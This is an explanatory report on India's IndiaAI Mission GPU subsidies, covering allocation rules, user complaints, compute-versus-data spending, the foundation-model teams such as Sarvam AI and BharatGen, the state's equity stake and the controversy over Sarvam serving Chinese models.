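The mission has already promised more than a quarter of its total ₹4,563 crore compute budget in subsidies. The estimate depends heavily on the type of chip, and at the two rates the official used as examples, it would be about ₹2,500 crore for Intel's Gaudi 2 and ₹7,360 crore for AMD's MI300X.

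The government could recover part of this from users. Its net cost would fall to about ₹2,000 crore if they took every hour and paid 60 per cent of the price, or to about ₹3,500 crore if they took half the hours at that rate. The actual contract could be smaller. Business Standard's account relies on unnamed officials and does not give the contract price or the share of each GPU's time that the government must buy. Long contracts also usually have lower rates.

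A ₹20,000 crore National Frontier AI and Compute Fund was still under discussion in September 2026. It would be almost twice the size of the IndiaAI Mission. The Hindi newspaper Jagran reported that month that K. B. S. Sidhu, a former senior civil servant in Punjab, wanted the state to get a share of the fund to support AI for farming, water management and the Punjabi language. The fund appears to be separate from an earlier plan, described in Outlook Business' *Explained*, to enlarge the mission itself to ₹20,000 crore.

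### Why users complain while GPUs stand idle

The way the mission allocates GPU time may partly explain why demand is weak even though startups had complained of a shortage. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) argues that the subsidy replaces a financial barrier with an administrative one. Its case for vetting is that subsidised computing is scarce and the government has to limit waste. That defence was reasonable when the scheme began, but it is weaker if thousands of GPUs have no users.

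The experts quoted in *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) disagree about who should get GPU time. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads an R&D company at the Indian Institute of Science, said that a first-come, first-served system would favour institutions that are good at writing proposals. He wanted researchers in fields such as multilingual AI and safety to receive a basic allotment with little paperwork. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY wanted the GPUs concentrated among a few strong players. The mission already distributes its subsidies in roughly the way Balaji prefers.

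Abhijeet Kate, co-founder of the cloud consultancy digiCloud Solutions, complained about short contracts and uncertain prices. A company that sells an AI service at a fixed price can't easily absorb a rise in its costs. He also said that a seven-day limit on leases was risky for firms adapting existing models. The limit can't apply to every contract, since the mission has rates for up to twelve months. L1 rates can only stay level or fall in later rounds, but a startup that plans around a 40 per cent subsidy can't be sure of getting it again for its next project.

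Demand is also moving from training towards inference. Kate estimated that training still uses about 80 per cent of GPU-hours, but that more than 60 per cent of the startups asking for access want it for inference. A monthly committee that approves projects one at a time suits inference poorly, because a company with a chatbot needs GPUs every day for as long as it has customers.

Subbarao complained that too many of the mission's GPUs suit inference rather than training large models. The first round does not support this, since H100s and H200s made up 14,376 of its 18,693 GPUs, or 77 per cent. He may be right about later rounds, for which MeitY's May 2025 announcement gives prices but no breakdown by type.

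He also wanted reliable service and pointed to past failures at AIRAWAT, a government machine outside this market. IndiaAI requires its suppliers to meet agreed service levels. The AIRAWAT failures are not evidence about private suppliers, but they show why researchers want these guarantees enforced.

### Computing or data

Some critics think the mission spends too much of its budget on computing. Sahdev, who argues against subsidising computing because its price is falling, drew on an analysis of the mission's budget by Takshashila's Bharath Reddy. According to a Hindi-language answer published by the Parliament of India, the mission set aside ₹199.55 crore for its datasets platform, or 2 per cent of the total. It budgeted 23 times as much for computing.

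Sahdev argued that text and speech in Indian languages are becoming harder to obtain because machine-written text is filling the web, elderly speakers of small languages are dying, and privacy rules are making collection more expensive. He wanted the government to spend additional money on paying people for recordings and digitising court records, radio archives and university theses. He accepted that researchers need GPUs and did not propose ending the subsidy.

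AIKosh, the IndiaAI Mission's datasets platform, grew from 367 datasets in May 2025 to 7,541 in February 2026, according to MeitY and PIB. Data collection also needs cheaper equipment than AI training, so a smaller budget does not necessarily mean neglect. But the number of datasets is a poor guide to their size or quality, and AIKosh had recorded only 26,000 downloads by December 2025. A public campaign to collect voice samples for the Bhashini translation programme had produced fewer than 80,000 usable ones, according to the Centre for Society and Policy, which is very few for a country with 22 officially recognised languages.

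Sahdev's point about falling prices applies more strongly to the October terms. Under the original scheme, the government can get cheaper computing at each new round, as it did when the H100 rate fell by 10 per cent in four months. With a five-year purchase at a fixed price, it would lose that advantage on 10,000 GPUs and could no longer spend the money on data.

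## What Indian foundation models received

More than 80% of the IndiaAI Mission's compute subsidy has gone to a small group of teams that build foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses. In 2025 the mission promised the best known of these teams, the Bengaluru startup Sarvam AI, enough GPU time to train Google's PaLM 2 about three times.

### Choosing the teams

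The IndiaAI Mission invited proposals at the start of 2025. It asked for teams with a record in AI research and plans for gathering data on neglected Indian subjects and keeping the model up to date. It chose Sarvam first, on 26 April, from a pool of 67 applicants, according to Indian Startup News' *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs*. The 67 were probably an early batch, since the mission had received 506 proposals by 30 April, according to MeitY. It chose three more startups in May.

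| Team | Plan in May 2025 | On the government's list of launched models, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam AI | 120-billion-parameter open-source language model | 30- and 105-billion-parameter models |
| Soket AI | 120-billion-parameter open-source model for defence, health and education | Not listed |
| Gnani AI | 14-billion-parameter voice model | Speech-to-speech model |
| Gan AI | 70-billion-parameter text-to-speech model | Not listed |

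The August list covers only some of the launched models, so Soket and Gan may have released work that it leaves out.

Eight teams joined in a second phase. *IndiaAI Mission*, from the news site Inc42, lists them as Tech Mahindra, Fractal Analytics, Avataar AI, Zenteiq, Genloop, Intellihealth, Shodh AI and BharatGen. PIB calls all twelve "startups", but Tech Mahindra is a large IT services company and BharatGen is a consortium led by IIT Bombay.

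By July 2026 the government had picked 20 proposals, 12 for large models and 8 for small models in particular fields, such as healthcare and language technology. Official replies differ on what the large models are. In July the IT minister told parliament that they were large language models, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission*. According to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*, his deputy called them large multimodal models two weeks later, which handle more than one kind of data, such as text and images. Neither label fits all twelve, since Avataar's model generates video and Gnani's converts speech to speech, while Sarvam's original plan was for a language model.

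### The terms

The call for proposals offered grants, compute credits or both, which the mission would release as each team reached agreed milestones. Teams could also take money from other sources. The mission might later invest more in return for shares, on mutually agreed terms, according to Outlook Business' *Govt May Take Equity Stake In AI model Makers*. The teams keep the intellectual property.

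Sources disagree on how much of the computing bill the state pays. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* put the share at 100 per cent for training a foundation model and 40 per cent for other work, relaying a report by the news site Moneycontrol that cited an unnamed person familiar with the scheme. Yet the same article gives Sarvam a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore on a project cost of ₹246.71 crore, which is 40 per cent. PIB's *India AI Stack* (2026) gives a third figure, "up to 25% of compute costs", which it describes as a mix of grants and equity.

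The first two figures are compatible if the mission pays 40 per cent as its ordinary subsidy and covers the rest in exchange for a claim on Sarvam's shares. Sarvam would then pay nothing up front, but only part of the support would be a gift. The full subsidy is therefore plausible, but no official figure confirms it, and PIB's 25 per cent does not fit this explanation.

### What 4,096 GPUs can do

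Sarvam was allotted 4,096 Nvidia H100s for six months, according to TICE News' *IndiaAI Mission Powers Sarvam’s Open Source Leap in AI*, which took the project cost from IndiaAI's website. Yotta supplied the GPUs. Running 4,096 GPUs for 180 days makes 177 lakh GPU-hours, so the project cost comes to ₹139 per GPU-hour. This is consistent with first-round prices, as it falls between the on-demand and twelve-month rates for an H100. The allotment is nearly twice the official total of 93.18 lakh GPU-hours, so that total leaves Sarvam out.

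The training this allows depends on how much of the chips' peak speed the software reaches. At 40 per cent, a good result for a large training run:

- 4,096 GPUs × 0.99 petaflops = about 4,050 AI petaflops at peak, with 16-bit numbers.
- 40 per cent of that is 1,620 petaflops sustained.
- Over 180 days, or 15.55 million seconds, this gives about 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

At 30 per cent of peak, the total would be 1.9 × 10^25. Both figures are upper limits for a single model, because developers also use GPU time for trial runs, failed runs and later refinement.

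Sarvam's allotment is more than three times PaLM 2's 7.3 × 10^24 operations (85,000 petaflop-days), so it was generous by the standard of early 2023. But the largest developers had far more compute by the time Sarvam received its allotment. At the same efficiency, the equivalent of 600,000 H100s that Meta expected to have would do Sarvam's six months of work in about 30 hours.

Sarvam may not have needed the whole allotment for its largest model. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). If a 105-billion-parameter model used every parameter for every token, 2.5 × 10^25 operations would be enough to train it on about 40 trillion tokens. But many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a fraction of the parameters for each token. A model of the same size that used a tenth of its parameters for each token and trained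 on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6.3 × 10^23 operations, or 2.5 per cent of the allotment. A model's parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how much public computing went into it.

### What Sarvam built

MeitY had expected a 120-billion-parameter model for government and public services. Sarvam's largest release under the mission has 105 billion parameters, and the company also released a 30-billion-parameter model. Sarvam had launched a 2-billion-parameter model before its selection and had a 24-billion-parameter model by May 2025.

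An early dispute concerned whether the public could freely use the models. Paras Chopra, founder of the software company Wingify, asked why privately funded startups were releasing their models openly while Sarvam's taxpayer-subsidised work stayed closed. Pratyush Kumar, a co-founder of Sarvam, answered that the state was getting equity in return for the computing it provided, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*. Sarvam nevertheless promised to release its models under permissive licences. Abhishek Singh, then the mission's chief executive, said the same would apply to every language model the government sponsored. The builders can still keep their intellectual property, since an owner can license a model to everyone.

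The two parliamentary replies, as ANI reported them, give the models' sizes but no test results. The Takshashila Institution wrote in February 2026 that American and Chinese models still had the most advanced reasoning, and that the Indian ones were meant mainly to help citizens use public services in their own languages. For that purpose, accuracy in Indian speech and text and a low running cost matter more than ranking among the world's strongest models. A model with only adequate general reasoning could still be worth the subsidy if it understood spoken Bhojpuri better than a foreign model did.

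In August 2026, Sarvam planned to release a larger model, with a trillion parameters, within six months, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *印度芯片补贴升级2.0，AI野心遭遇百种方言考验* (2026). Hemant Mohapatra, a partner at the venture capital firm Lightspeed, predicted that it would be very competitive globally. According to the same article, it would still be smaller than the top American and Chinese models. Sarvam's 2025 GPU allotment would be enough to train such a model on only about 4 trillion tokens if it used every parameter for every token, so the company would need either a mixture-of-experts design or many more GPUs.

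### The state as a shareholder

In June 2026 the government was preparing to take 1 to 2 per cent of Sarvam, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*, which drew on The Economic Times. Sarvam had issued the state compulsorily convertible debentures, a form of debt that must turn into shares, in return for subsidised GPUs rather than cash. The debentures were expected to convert during a $300 million funding round that valued the company at about $1.5 billion. An official said the mission's support had to produce some return for the state, even though it was not a direct investment.

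The size of the expected stake weakly supports the reports of a full subsidy. At ₹87 to the dollar, the full project cost of ₹246.71 crore is about $28 million, or 1.9 per cent of $1.5 billion. The 40 per cent subsidy is about $11 million, or 0.8 per cent. The expected stake is closer to the first percentage, but such debentures often convert at a discount, which could raise the stake from the smaller subsidy into the same range.

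It is unclear whether the conversion has taken place. Either way, the state would be a minor shareholder. The IT company HCLTech paid $150 million for 10.46 per cent in the same round, according to Business Standard (2026), and has far more reason and power to influence what Sarvam sells. telecomlive's *AI mission startups face funding gap* reports that most of the other selected startups had raised only a fraction of the $234 million that Sarvam collected in the round's first instalment. The GPU subsidy does not cover engineers, data or the cost of serving customers, so these companies may find it hard to turn a trained model into a business.

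### The dispute over Chinese models

On 17 November 2026 Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan warned that reliance on foreign AI could make India a digital colony, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). That week Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service that runs AI models for paying customers on computers in India. It offers Sarvam's own model and models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI. The Chinese models are all open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The launch set off an online backlash, Bloomberg reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026).

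Critics objected that a company with privileged access to public GPUs was building a business on foreign models. On 25 November, the government denied that Sarvam had misused government support. It said the aid was for developing Indian models and that the company's commercial services were separate, according to ANI's report in Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026). Sarvam added that its commercial platform runs on GPUs bought with private investment.

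If that is correct, the charge of misuse is wrong. Part of the objection remains, though, because a company that gets its training hardware from the state can spend more of its own money on other things. Sarvam's choice of catalogue also suggests that its own models do not meet all of its customers' needs.

Running a foreign model in India still differs from renting one abroad, because customers' data can stay in the country and a foreign government can't switch off a copy that Sarvam has already downloaded. The risk of losing access was real in June 2026, when the United States blocked exports of two of Anthropic's most advanced models on national security grounds. Sarvam would depend on the Chinese developers for new versions, but it could keep using the ones it has. Raghavan's warning applies more strongly to services that run entirely on foreign companies' servers.

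In early November the government was considering asking sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). That would give the subsidised companies customers whether or not their models were the best available.

In *India Wants AI Champions, Where Is Its AI Industry?*, Srinath Sridharan, a corporate adviser, and Anand Venkatanarayanan, a security researcher, blamed government policy more than Sarvam. They argued that subsidising a few chosen companies can't create an industry, which also needs firms making chips, applications and security products. They pointed out that India has no mature security standard for companies that run AI models, although stolen prompts and answers from such services sell for about $1,000 a terabyte.

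The critics' evidence on the subsidy came from ThePrint, which analysed 304 approvals on the mission's portal up to 8 October 2026. Nine model builders held ₹1,058 crore of the ₹1,275 crore committed, or 83 per cent. Government bodies had 12.5 per cent. Researchers and students had ₹10 crore between them, or 0.8 per cent, and some of their awards were worth only ₹18. Some bias towards model builders is unavoidable, because training a large model takes thousands of GPUs and most research projects don't need that many. But the gap is too wide for that difference alone to explain the critics' complaint about access for small users.

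### BharatGen

BharatGen, an academic project, received the largest known award. MeitY allocated it ₹988.6 crore, according to The Tribune's *India’s sovereign AI BharatGen secures Rs 988.6 crore under IndiaAI Mission*. This is ten times Sarvam's listed subsidy and four times the full cost of Sarvam's project. BharatGen plans to build models of up to a trillion parameters, smaller models for particular uses, and tools for speech and images.

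If BharatGen spent the whole sum on H100s at Sarvam's price, it would get about 710 lakh GPU-hours. The true figure is probably lower, because at least some of the award must be for something other than the portal's GPUs. BharatGen's award and Sarvam's subsidy add up to ₹1,087 crore, which is more than the ₹1,058 crore ThePrint gives for all model builders. Even so, the award probably accounts for much of the growth in the mission's commitments. Compute subsidies stood at ₹440 crore in November 2025, according to the Centre for Society and Policy, and had passed ₹1,100 crore by February.

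BharatGen has concentrated on covering many languages. In February 2026 the science minister, Jitendra Singh, told parliament that BharatGen would finish text models in all 22 officially recognised languages that month. Speech and vision models were already available in 15, Kanchwala (2026) reported in *BharatGen AI To Complete Text Models In 22 Indian Languages This Month*. By August the government listed BharatGen's multilingual models among those already launched. Companies have to favour languages whose speakers will pay, so it is sensible for a publicly funded consortium to cover small languages. The trillion-parameter goal is harder to justify this way, because Sarvam is pursuing the same goal with both private and state money.

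### Did anyone train on the state's machines?

The government's AI supercomputers could also have served these teams. The Centre for Society and Policy describes AIRAWAT as a shared facility for training large models and for experimental work on foundation models. PIB lists language processing among the uses of AIRAWAT and the NSM's PARAM Siddhi-AI. Neither account connects these machines to a team the mission selected, and Sarvam's allotment was on Yotta's GPUs.

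AIRAWAT and Siddhi-AI are small enough that it is unlikely any team trained a leading model on them. Measured the same way, their combined peak speed is about a twentieth of that of Sarvam's H100s. At the same efficiency, and with no other users, the two machines would take about ten years to do what Sarvam's allotment could do in six months.

BharatGen is the team most likely to have run small experiments on state hardware, because IIT Bombay has its own NSM machine. The government is setting up a secure cluster of 3,000 next-generation GPUs for "sovereign and strategic" AI, according to PIB. It would be the first state system large enough to train models the size of those Sarvam has released without taking years.
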